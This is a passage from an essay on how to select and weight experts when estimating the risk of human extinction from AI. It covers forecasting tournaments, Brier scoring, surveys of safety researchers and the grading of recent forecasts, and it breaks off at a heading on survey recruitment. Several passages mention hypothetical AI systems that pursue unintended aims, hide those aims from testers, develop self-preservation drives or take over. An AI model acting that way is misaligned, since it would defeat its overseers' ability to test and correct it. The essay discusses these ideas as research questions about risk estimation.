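Before looking for experts within a field, somebody has to decide which fields are relevant, and Collins and Evans admit that they have almost nothing to say about this choice. They suggest only that a legitimate field should be continuous with the science that already bears on the problem. Sheep farming, for example, is continuous with the ecology of radiation, but astrology is not. Experiments on misbehaving models meet this criterion easily, since any machine learning researcher can repeat them. It is harder to tell whether arguments about the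 motives of superintelligent systems meet it.

People also disagree about what counts as AI safety. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) find some appeal in the simple view that a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, but argue that this view conflicts with how safety researchers and organisations think and talk about their field. Under the simple view, somebody who studies discrimination by hiring software is a safety researcher. An organiser who invites "AI safety experts" will get different people, and probably a different estimate of P(doom), depending on whether such researchers count.

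Collins and Evans discuss an objection from their colleagues that people can recognise the experts only after a controversy has ended. They answer that political decisions cannot wait that long, so somebody has to name the experts while the outcome is unknown. Organisers of studies on AI risk are in the same position and should expect some of their choices to look wrong later.

### The candidates

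Machine learning authors are the easiest to find, since conferences publish their names, and the ESPAI draws on them. They know how training works and where current methods fail, but fewer of them have inside knowledge of the newest systems. According to *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, an academic could train a language model on a handful of chips less than a decade ago, but the breakthroughs behind GPT came from a company, OpenAI. People who choose a career in building AI may also be less inclined than others to think it dangerous, and pressure from industry could bias their answers in the same direction. Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, quotes Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who argue that the power, wealth and ideology of a few industrialists appear to limit what mainstream computer science publications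 can print.

Safety researchers have spent the most time on AI risk. They know the arguments about loss of control, the standard objections and the experiments on models that deceive or resist correction. Most of them have no particular knowledge of how governments or armies behave. People often join the field because they already worry about AI, so a poll of its members partly reflects who chose to join. Their grants and reputations also depend on the problem being serious. Many built their careers outside academia, in the field's own institutions. According to Transformer's article, these institutions shed academia's baggage and perhaps some of its strengths.

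Staff of AI companies see models months before anyone else and know which safeguards their employers actually use, but they often cannot talk about either. Their pay may depend on the company's value, though it's hard to say which way this biases them, since talk of extreme danger can invite regulation but also advertise the product's power. Anyone who finds the work indefensible has reason to refuse the job or leave it, so a survey of current staff will miss some of the most worried people who have had access to unreleased models.

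Generalist forecasters have practice in turning evidence into probabilities, which few specialists get, but they usually depend on others for the technical facts. They earn their reputations on questions that are settled within months or a few years, where expecting little change is often a good strategy. That habit could lead them to underestimate the risk from AI if its future is unlike the recent past, but otherwise it is a strength. Superforecasters in the XPT gave a much lower risk of extinction from AI than the AI experts did, and their habit of expecting little change could have made their estimates either too low or more accurate than the experts'.

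Studies of AI risk most easily leave out specialists in other risks, in economics and in government. Collins and Evans give a good reason to include them. They call a subject such as global warming a "reflexive historical science", because its long-term outcome depends on what people do about it, and they conclude that the study of politics, regulation and society belongs among its technical inputs. AI risk fits this description at least as well. But an epidemiologist or a diplomat may imagine AI as only a slightly better version of the products they already use. Those who accept an invitation to discuss AI catastrophes are probably more interested in the subject than their colleagues, and some may see AI risk as competing with their own field for attention and money.

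### Different experts for different parts

In his post on gathering views for MTAIR, Manheim points out that who counts as an expert depends on the proposition. For disputes about definitions, he looks to the AI safety community and adjacent communities. For other questions, the right people may be machine learning researchers, cognitive scientists or evolutionary biologists. This matters for a question like "Will AI cause human extinction by 2100?", which can be split into five questions, each assuming that the previous answers were yes.

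| Sub-question | People with relevant knowledge | What they are badly placed to judge |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability.** Will AI systems become able to overpower humanity? | Machine learning researchers, company staff, economists who study computing, and forecasters for the next few years | Whether current trends will last for decades |
| **Goals.** Will some of these systems have aims that conflict with human survival? | Safety researchers and others who study training, with cognitive scientists and evolutionary biologists on how aims arise | Systems very unlike any that exist |
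| **Deployment.** Will people give such systems enough freedom to act on those aims? | Company managers, economists, regulators, and historians of technology | Whether a system could hide its aims from testers |
| **Human response.** Will people fail to stop the systems in time? | Specialists in computer security, emergency planning and military command | How fast and how cleverly the systems would act |
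| **Lethality.** Will the systems' actions kill everyone? | Specialists in epidemics, nuclear war and food supply | Methods that no human has thought of |

No group in the table is competent on more than two or three rows. Someone who gives a single P(doom) is therefore answering several of these questions as a layperson, and readers can't tell which ones from the final figure. An organiser could ask everyone about every row, record which rows each person has worked on, and see whether the specialists on a row answer differently from the rest.

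The row on lethality is easy to overlook because people who worry about AI often discuss takeover and extinction together. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has guessed that an AI takeover would lead to literal human extinction about a quarter of the time. Someone who accepted that guess and put the chance of takeover at 20 per cent would put the chance of extinction by this route at 5 per cent. Specialists in epidemics could improve on such a guess for known means of killing, such as an engineered virus, because they know how many people live in remote places and how diseases die out. But their expertise doesn't cover whether a hostile system would have any reason to hunt down the survivors, which again depends on its goals.

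So separate groups cannot each take a row and work on it alone. The specialist in epidemics needs a safety researcher to describe the system, and the safety researcher may be wrong about what a virus can do. People with interactional expertise are useful on a panel for this reason.

Claims to expertise are weakest in the goals row. Researchers can study the aims of existing models, with difficulty, but beyond that they reason by analogy with evolution or from general arguments about intelligent agents. Most people who have worked through these arguments belong to one community. This creates a problem in choosing experts that splitting the question cannot solve.

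### When only the worried can answer

Manheim's example is the question of whether "mesa-optimizers" will emerge. A mesa-optimizer is, roughly, a trained model that itself searches for ways to achieve some objective, which may differ from the one its developers trained it on. Researchers still debate the definition, so two people who answer yes may be agreeing with different claims. Most people who aren't already concerned about the idea don't know the term well enough to give a useful answer, and Manheim notes that this biases the results.

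The reasoning is circular. The organiser wants to know whether the idea deserves concern, and so asks people who understand it. Most of them came to understand it because they already thought it deserved concern, so their answers confirm that informed people are concerned.

The effect can be strong. Suppose 1,000 machine learning researchers hear a one-sentence account of mesa-optimizers, and 100 of them find the danger plausible. Of those 100, 80 go on to read the literature, but only 90 of the other 900 do. Suppose also that the reading changes nobody's mind. A survey limited to people who know the literature would find that 80 out of 170, or 47 per cent, consider the danger plausible, compared with 10 per cent of all the researchers. Readers of the survey would naturally conclude that studying the subject makes people worry.

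Specialists in every field are partly self-selected. Volcanologists tend to be people who find volcanoes interesting, but people don't discount their eruption warnings for that reason, because the forecasts can be checked against actual eruptions. Research on the goals of future AI systems has no comparable test yet, so self-selection still affects the answers experts give.

An organiser can try to avoid the difficulty by asking in plain language whether a trained system might pursue aims that its developers did not intend. More people can answer that question, but they may have in mind anything from a chatbot that flatters its users to a system that plots to escape. The organiser could instead teach the concept before asking, but an organiser who believes in the risk may write a lesson that persuades people as well as informs them.

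Collins's test with the physicists suggests a third approach. The organiser could ask sceptics to explain the case for mesa-optimizers as a believer would, mix their explanations with those of real believers, and see whether safety researchers can tell them apart. A sceptic who passes has shown that they understand the case without agreeing with it, and a vocabulary test would miss such people. Believers could take the same test on the case against. The test would be slow and many researchers would refuse to take it, but it separates understanding from agreement, which most surveys of AI experts mix together.

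### Knowledge or membership

Severin Field's survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, has the best data on how familiarity with these ideas relates to concern. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, along with about 100 doctoral students, some personal contacts and safety researchers from a fellowship in Cambridge. About 10 per cent (111 people) replied. They first rated how well they knew four concepts from machine learning and four from AI safety. Next they read a short passage, either a warning about AI or an ordinary news story that didn't discuss existential risk. They then rated their agreement with nine statements, which Field had drawn from common objections in 42 earlier interviews with AI researchers.

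Field identifies two sets of beliefs. People with the first, "AI as a controllable tool", think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that operators can always turn them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overblown. People with the second, "AI as an uncontrollable agent", expect advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control. The evidence is a network of correlations between answers, which shows which beliefs tend to go together. Many respondents may therefore hold some beliefs from each set, although Field describes the experts as clustering into the two viewpoints.

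Either 77 or 78 per cent (the paper gives both figures) agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43 per cent agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth of the sample must have agreed with both statements. Presumably they think a risk can be worth some researchers' concern and still be smaller than its loudest critics claim.

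The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with safety concepts. According to the paper's abstract, only 21 per cent of respondents had "heard of" instrumental convergence, but in the body that figure is the share who knew the idea well or fairly well. Among those who knew about scalable oversight, 15 per cent thought people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 per cent of the rest.

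Field treats familiarity as knowledge in suggesting that sceptics simply don't know the literature, and several of the results count against that suggestion. The correlation between knowing instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that the risks are overstated was only 0.23, so one accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in the other. The safety researchers, who were both well versed and very worried, could have produced much of that correlation alone. The percentages are consistent with a group of only about eight safety researchers, and most came from the fellowship that funded the study. The reading passages also barely changed anyone's views, though five minutes with one excerpt is a weak test of what a year of study might do.

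A sceptic could also use the survey to argue the opposite, that alarm comes from not knowing how the systems work, because the most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with machine learning concepts. The evidence is too thin to justify this conclusion, but the argument has the same form as the one about sceptics and safety concepts.

If familiarity with a community's terms instead shows membership of that community, people should be able to hold its ideas without knowing the terms. Most of Field's respondents were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, yet 51 per cent agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, which is close to what the term means. A screening question about vocabulary would have excluded some of these people. But membership cannot be the whole explanation, because scalable oversight and instrumental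 convergence have arguments behind them, and people who have never encountered those arguments cannot have weighed them.

Collins would probably refuse to choose. He defines an expert as someone whom a specialist community has socialised, because most of what experts know is tacit and they pick it up by spending time with one another. On his account, a person acquires the knowledge by joining the school. He accepts that experts can therefore be wrong, and that even astrology has them. This definition suits a study of what safety researchers believe, but it is little help in estimating the risk, because it doesn't require experts to be right.

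### What sampling one community does

*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, traces this school to the ideas of existential risk, AI safety and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The paper examines four ways in which the community develops and spreads its ideas: career advice and web forums, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. According to a summary of the project from Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy, the community's culture fuses moral convictions with claims to knowledge, and anyone evaluating those claims has to understand this.

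An organiser should be worried that forecasting is on that list. If the community spreads its beliefs partly by publishing forecasts, a new survey of its members will record some opinions that earlier surveys helped to form, and the respondents may be, in Goldman's terms, reflecting one another.

Defenders of the field can reasonably reply that physicists and doctors also advise newcomers, run forums and award prizes, and that how people came to a belief does not show that it is false. The worry predates the community, and Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*, which draws on Ahmed's work, points to a 1960 essay in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that machines might come to dominate people. Members of the field also look for its faults. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) asked interviewees what big mistakes the community had made, and asked them to answer from their own model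 of the world without deferring to others.

Ahmed's own view seems harsher than these replies allow. The notes to a podcast interview, *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, describe the field as a community sustained by its own spiral of urgency and rooted in American hostility to China. Fear of China could explain why some people want American companies to build advanced AI first, but it doesn't explain well why others, such as Irving, want everyone to pause.

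The more modest criticism, that members' opinions are not independent, survives all of this. Two surveys show what it means in practice.

In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk at a handful of organisations, and 44 replied. One question asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The median answer was 30 per cent and the mean about 40. The respondents from MIRI had a mean of 80 per cent. Excluding them and those who named no employer lowered the mean to about 28 per cent. Including or excluding one small institute can therefore change a survey's headline figure substantially, especially if that figure is a mean.

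Other researchers surveyed an overlapping set of organisations at around the same time and got a median of 10 per cent for existential catastrophe due to AI. Their question also covered deliberate misuse, which should have pushed the answers up. They sent it to more organisations, and only one of the 43 respondents who named an employer worked at MIRI, compared with five of 27 in Bensinger's survey. Because the questions also differed, nobody can say how much of the gap between the two surveys came from the choice of people.

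Bensinger had also predicted that at least 80 per cent of safety researchers at five leading organisations would put more than a 10 per cent chance on a drastic loss caused by unsolved technical problems. On a closely related question, 11 of the 19 qualifying respondents (58 per cent) did so. Even a well-connected insider had misjudged his colleagues, which supports using surveys to describe a community's views.

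The second survey polled 59 leaders and thinkers in February 2026, before they attended the Summit on Existential Security. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25 per cent. Answers ranged from 5 to 95 per cent, although plenty of AI researchers and forecasters put the risk below 5 per cent. According to a caveat in the summary of the results, the respondents had probably already concluded that such risks deserve attention.

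One reader objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they agreed with a cluster of ideas, given them memos by central members of that cluster, polled them, and then presented the results as what leaders in AI safety think. This reader guessed that the cluster represented about 30 per cent of thinking on the subject. One of the people who ran the survey agreed that the event selected for certain views but replied that attendees' votes had decided which memos became prominent, and that many attendees had probably answered the survey before reading any. Another reader pointed out that people who expect advanced AI to be far off, or who care mainly about AI's present harms, seldom become "AI safety leaders".

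A better check on diversity than counting participants, proposed in a further comment, is to ask whether each camp's strongest critics of the consensus were invited. The camps listed included MIRI, campaigners for a pause, academic machine learning researchers and Anthropic staff. An organiser can apply this idea before sending invitations by asking members of each camp to name the opponents whose arguments they find hardest to answer, and recruiting those people first. The resulting panel would not be a representative sample of any group, and its average answer would mean little, but a few members would be able to understand the question about mesa-optimizers and still answer no.

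## Checking whether past accuracy identifies the experts

A panel chosen for its disagreements will give widely differing answers, and the organiser still has to decide whom to trust. Goldman thought a track record might be a novice's best evidence, which suggests a procedure that needs no agreement about credentials. The organiser asks everyone some questions whose answers will be known within a few years, scores the responses, and gives the most accurate people more weight on questions that nobody can check in time. This works only if skill at short-range forecasting carries over to the long-range questions.

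### How to score a forecast

A scoring rule turns a stated probability and an outcome into a number. The rule is proper if people get their best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe. A common choice for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score:

(*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the stated probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect score is 0, the worst possible is 1, and someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25.

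Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability *q* but states *p*. The score to expect is then

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The last term doesn't depend on *p*, and the one before it is smallest when *p* equals *q*, so the forecaster does best by being honest. A rule whose penalty was just the distance between *p* and *o* would not be proper, because someone who believed an event had a 30 per cent chance would do best by stating zero.

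In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, in 2022 superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance, and domain experts (people chosen for knowledge of a subject, whatever their forecasting record) had given it 8.6 per cent. The superforecasters' Brier score was therefore (0.023 − 1)², or about 0.95, and the experts' was about 0.84, both very poor. If no system had reached the standard, the scores would have been about 0.0005 and 0.007, putting the superforecasters very slightly ahead.

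The Brier score rewards both calibration, which is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, and the ability to distinguish events that will occur from those that won't. Suppose two out of ten events occur. A forecaster who gave each of the ten a 20 per cent chance is perfectly calibrated and averages 0.16. Another who gave 80 per cent to the two that occurred and 5 per cent to the rest averages 0.01, a better score.

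Scores of this kind can identify real skill. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) gives results for a set of questions from ForecastBench, a public test of forecasting. The median answer of about eight superforecasters per question scored 0.111, and the median answer of about 49 members of the public scored 0.145.

Accuracy scores are nearly useless for comparing estimates of extinction risk. If people are still alive in 2100, estimates of 3 per cent and 0.38 per cent will have Brier scores less than 0.001 apart. Survival is only about 1.03 times as likely on the lower estimate as on the higher one, so even in 2100 it would be very weak evidence about which was better.

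### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, a group that develops and tests forecasting methods, ran the XPT from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters and half domain experts. The experts worked on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats and other dangers. The superforecasters had earned the title in earlier tournaments, with a year or two of accurate answers to questions such as who would win a foreign election or what gold would cost. Ezra Karger, one of the organisers, explains the design in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), a podcast interview. It had four stages:

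1. Participants made forecasts alone and wrote down their reasons.
2. They joined teams of their own kind, experts with experts and superforecasters with superforecasters, and revised their forecasts.
3. The organisers merged these teams, so that each contained both kinds, and asked for another revision.
4. Each team looked at the forecasts of other teams and revised once more.

Every participant estimated the risks of extinction and catastrophe by 2030, 2050 and 2100, and also answered a random selection from 45 shorter-range questions. The organisers spent about six months on definitions. They defined "catastrophe" as the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years and "extinction" as a fall in the population to below 5,000, according to *The Extinction Tournament*, an essay on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten.

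Nobody can be paid for correctly predicting extinction after it happens, so the organisers paid for accuracy on questions that would resolve and for explanations that teammates voted the most useful. They also paid participants for predicting one another's forecasts, which the organisers could check immediately.

| Median estimate for 2100 | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
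| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| Extinction from non-human causes, such as asteroids | 0.004% | Almost the same |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |

The expert figure for each risk comes from specialists in that risk. The two groups agreed about asteroids, which counts against the idea that experts are more pessimistic about everything. Where good data on the past existed, both groups used them in much the same way.

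On AI, the experts and superforecasters disagreed less about the technology than about its effects. The experts' median date for an advanced AI system, which the organisers defined by a long list of abilities, was 2046, and the superforecasters' was 2060. But the AI experts gave a 25 per cent chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 per cent in some year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2 to 3 per cent.

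The organisers had hoped to get a better estimate by combining the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill. But Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion, neither group had materially moved the other. The institute went back to a few participants in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and most of them still didn't want to change their forecasts.

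### Why nobody moved

Karger and colleagues find this puzzling if the participants were methodically weighing each new piece of evidence, but less so if people look for confirmation of what they already think, especially when they won't soon be embarrassed by the outcome. In support, they report that strong believers in AI risk made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and overestimated how worried other people were.

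A more charitable explanation for the pattern is that the forecasters expect the danger to come from systems far more capable than today's. Someone who believes that should expect the next few years to be ordinary and a later period to be dangerous, so their forecasts would look the same as those of someone trying to avoid embarrassment.

Another result has a similar weakness. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the people who best predicted other participants' views gave lower estimates of every risk. The institute is testing this ability as an early sign of good long-range judgement. But people tend to assume that others think somewhat as they do, and most answers in the tournament were low. A participant who put extinction at 0.1 per cent could therefore predict the group's answer fairly well without much insight, while one who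 put it at 40 per cent had to imagine a very different outlook.

Some participants blamed the tournament itself. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he saw only a small part of the event. He thought he knew as much about AI risk as the experts he met. In his account, which Astral Codex Ten quotes, he also complains that the debate was spread too thinly over 59 questions. He wanted to focus on a few central disputes, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability.

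Others described their frustrations in comments on the institute's announcement. One doubted that written comment threads were suited to such complex subjects and had wanted to set up calls. Another spent about 90 minutes on one initial forecast about pandemics and often waited more than a week for a reply, by which time they no longer remembered the details clearly. This participant's team was about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. By the end, 51 per cent of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters, so the people with the most specialist knowledge were the most likely to leave.

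These complaints are fair, but a better debate might not have produced agreement. In a later study of cruxes, the members of a smaller group each spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on AI risk, and their views still barely converged.

Recruitment is a more serious problem because it affects how to interpret the gap between the groups. About 42 per cent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters, so the tournament compared two communities as well as two kinds of skill. One commenter added that spending months debating the end of the world with strangers is a strange decision for a specialist, whereas superforecasters enter tournaments all the time. The experts who agreed to take part may have been unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including the idea that AI could kill everyone.

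In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Karger describes selection that could work the other way. The most worried experts may not have taken part because they were too busy trying to reduce the risks. Three superforecasters told him that they declined because they thought the experts were wrong, so those who stayed may have been more worried than superforecasters in general. Nobody knows which effect was largest. Karger concludes that the truth need not lie between the two groups' figures, and a reader who takes their midpoint is assuming that it does.

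### The first 38 answers

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores forecasts on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that chance could easily produce. A comparison group of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

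So the participants knew something, but individually they did not beat the simple methods of predicting no change or extending the current trend. These methods had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, but it still did not beat extending the trend.

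The AI outcomes surprised the participants most. Besides the Olympiad, they had forecast scores on three benchmarks: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). Superforecasters had assigned probabilities of 9.3, 7.2 and 20.1 per cent to the scores that models achieved, while the experts had assigned 21.4, 25 and 43.5 per cent. Across all four outcomes, the superforecasters averaged 9.7 per cent and the experts 24.6 per cent.

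The experts may have forecast AI more accurately because they understood it better, but the climate questions suggest that they may simply have expected more from technology in general. The experts' median forecast was that green hydrogen would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. Experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million and the actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts were more optimistic about technology on both subjects, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate. The four AI outcomes also provide less evidence than four independent outcomes would, because the rapid improvement of language models contributed to all of them.

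### What the missing correlation means

The institute also checked whether the more accurate forecasters held different views on long-term risk. The correlations between short-range accuracy and estimates of the various long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Both worried and unworried people appeared at every level of accuracy, so an organiser could not have used the accuracy rankings to identify the right P(doom).

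This is good evidence against a strong version of the proposal. If short-range accuracy were closely tied to a particular view of the risk, even 38 questions should have shown it. Neither group can cite its record in this tournament as support for its view of extinction risk, or as a reason to dismiss the other group.

The result cannot show that forecasting skill is irrelevant to judging the risk, because a score on 38 questions contains a lot of luck, which weakens any correlation between scores and estimates of AI risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that true skill had a correlation of 0.3 with lower estimates, but only a quarter of the variation in scores came from skill. The expected correlation between scores and lower estimates would then be 0.3 × √0.25, or 0.15. With 169 participants, chance alone often produces correlations of up to about 0.15 in either direction, so the study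 could easily have missed the connection.

Asking more questions would reduce the role of luck, but it would not show whether worried or unworried people are more accurate if both groups make the same predictions. Before the results were in, Karger's team compared the third of participants most concerned about AI with the least concerned third, and found little difference in their median short-range forecasts. For this reason, Karger expected a muddled result and said it would be wishful thinking to expect two years of outcomes to reveal who was right.

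Some questions due in 2030 should be more informative. For example, superforecasters gave a 1 per cent chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists, while the experts gave 9 per cent. If he does, the experts will have given the outcome nine times the probability that the superforecasters did. If he doesn't, the superforecasters will gain very little credit, because both groups thought he probably wouldn't.

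A commenter on the institute's announcement noticed that, outside the tournament, several of the people and groups with outstanding records in Alexander's forecasting contests also put the risk from AI higher than the average superforecaster did. The commenter admitted that this was a handful of cases, noticed after the fact by someone who was also worried. These cases still show that forecasters with good records can disagree with the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 per cent.

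AI systems may soon make it possible to separate forecasting skill from luck, because a bot can answer thousands of questions, which would let an organiser measure its skill much more precisely than a person's. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, a lead far too small to distinguish from chance. A precise measurement of a bot's skill would still not show whether that skill extends to forecasting extinction. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) treats an equivalent question as the main one still open for AI forecasters, which is how quickly their performance declines as questions become less like the usual kind.

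### Later forecasts of AI progress

In 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared, the superforecasters and experts were forecasting three years ahead. Later forecasters had more recent evidence and often predicted over shorter periods, and some of them did much better.

Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed 421 people's forecasts for 2025, collected in a survey by the website AI Digest. Most respondents found the survey through its newsletter or social media. They were fairly new to the field and very worried about AI. Three-quarters of them gave more than a 10 per cent chance that machines able to outperform people at every task would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

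| Forecast for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human baseline = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
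| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

The respondents' benchmark forecasts were mostly close, although they badly underestimated scores on Cybench. Their forecasts of AI's effects outside the laboratory were much less accurate. Revenue grew faster than they expected, and public concern grew more slowly.

This crowd of worried people predicted benchmark scores more accurately than the XPT's superforecasters had, but that doesn't show that worried people forecast better, because they were predicting one year ahead and were shown the current scores. Comparing respondents within the survey is fairer, and again accuracy did not distinguish the camps. Respondents who expected machines to outperform people at everything by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later, and the small difference favoured the later group.

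In November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute announced its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in which it asks the same people new questions every month. They include AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. Sarma and colleagues think such a panel may reveal which experts change their minds most appropriately when new evidence arrives. A single tournament is poor at showing this skill, which may matter more than initial accuracy if the technology keeps changing.

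Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, LEAP asked what score the best model would reach on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert had predicted.

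A reader's comment on the institute's article makes this look less dramatic. GPT-5.2 solved five of the test's 15 problems. The best earlier models had solved only one each, but three different ones between them. On that count, GPT-5.2 added two to the problems AI had already solved. The forecast was still far too low, but an organiser should be wary of scoring forecasters on a benchmark where one problem changes the result by nearly seven percentage points.

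The widest comparison is Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Benjamin Todd, a writer and member of the LEAP panel, scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. When the leaders said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to 18 months.

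Todd expected AI to score 32 per cent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most people predicted, but it reached 94 per cent by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue to be $90 billion by the end of the year, but by Todd's count it was $100 billion by July. The largest error was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar reward. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the seven in September 2026. These researchers had published at top conferences, so their credentials did not prevent this kind of error any more than a forecasting record did.

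Todd's scoring is informal, and he chose which forecasts to discuss. His ranking of the groups nevertheless agrees with the XPT's results on AI, where the experts also underestimated the pace of progress and the superforecasters underestimated it even more. People who expect very fast progress have made the opposite mistake. *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly takes over AI research and endangers humanity, included many numerical predictions for 2025. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculate that progress on those measures ran at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75 per cent. Both work at the project that wrote the scenario.

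### Does underestimating progress mean underestimating danger?

If superforecasters underestimated what AI would be able to do, they may also have underestimated how much harm it could cause. An AI system would have to be very capable to overpower humanity, and the sooner such a system exists, the less time people have to prepare. McCluskey says that many superforecasters in the XPT thought recent progress was the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments. Events have since discredited that view, so risk estimates that relied on it should rise.

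The superforecasters' habit of expecting little change could also cause both errors. There is some direct evidence that forecasters have also underestimated dangerous abilities. Respondents in Epoch AI's review gave a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high during 2025, which it did.

However, the XPT's two groups disagreed mostly about what would follow from advanced AI. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked superforecasters to suppose that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070. Their median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 rose from 0.38 to 1 per cent. A superforecaster who now accepts that advanced AI will arrive early should therefore move their estimate towards the experts', but 1 per cent is only a third of the experts' 3 per cent. The rest of the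 gap concerns questions such as whether people can control the systems and whether governments would step in, and benchmark scores are little evidence about either.

Fast progress on AI tests has also had smaller effects on society than one might expect. Todd notes that he and most other forecasters correctly predicted no large effects on economic output or employment by now. Superforecasters who doubted that capable AI would quickly transform the world underestimated how fast its capabilities would improve, but they have not yet been proved wrong about its effects on society.

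The experts' higher estimates may also reflect a general outlook more than knowledge of AI. XPT participants who gave higher risks for AI also tended to give higher risks for nuclear war and biological threats. Someone who thinks civilisation is fragile will reach a high P(doom) from almost any forecast of AI progress, so being right about that progress does little to support their P(doom).

The underestimates are therefore a reason to distrust superforecasters on whether AI will become able to overpower humanity (the capability row of the earlier table). They are a much weaker reason to distrust superforecasters on goals, human response or lethality, where neither group has a relevant record. An organiser can separate these questions by asking for conditional estimates, as the XPT's organisers did after the tournament. If a forecaster gives separate estimates of how likely a very capable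 system is by 2040 and how likely extinction would be if one existed, a reader can replace the first with a better forecast and keep the second.

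## Recruiting respondents and wording the questions

Readers can only use a forecaster's estimate if they know which question the forecaster was answering, and a survey's figures also depend on who chose to reply. Organisers can influence both through the invitation and the wording of the questions. The ESPAI is a good case study because its organisers have published their methods in detail and critics have criticised most of them.

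Katja Grace's team ran the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In AI Impacts' 2025 FAQ, Grace described the 2024 results as "coming soon", but Sarma and colleagues cite no wave later than 2023 in their April 2026 review.

### How the ESPAI recruits

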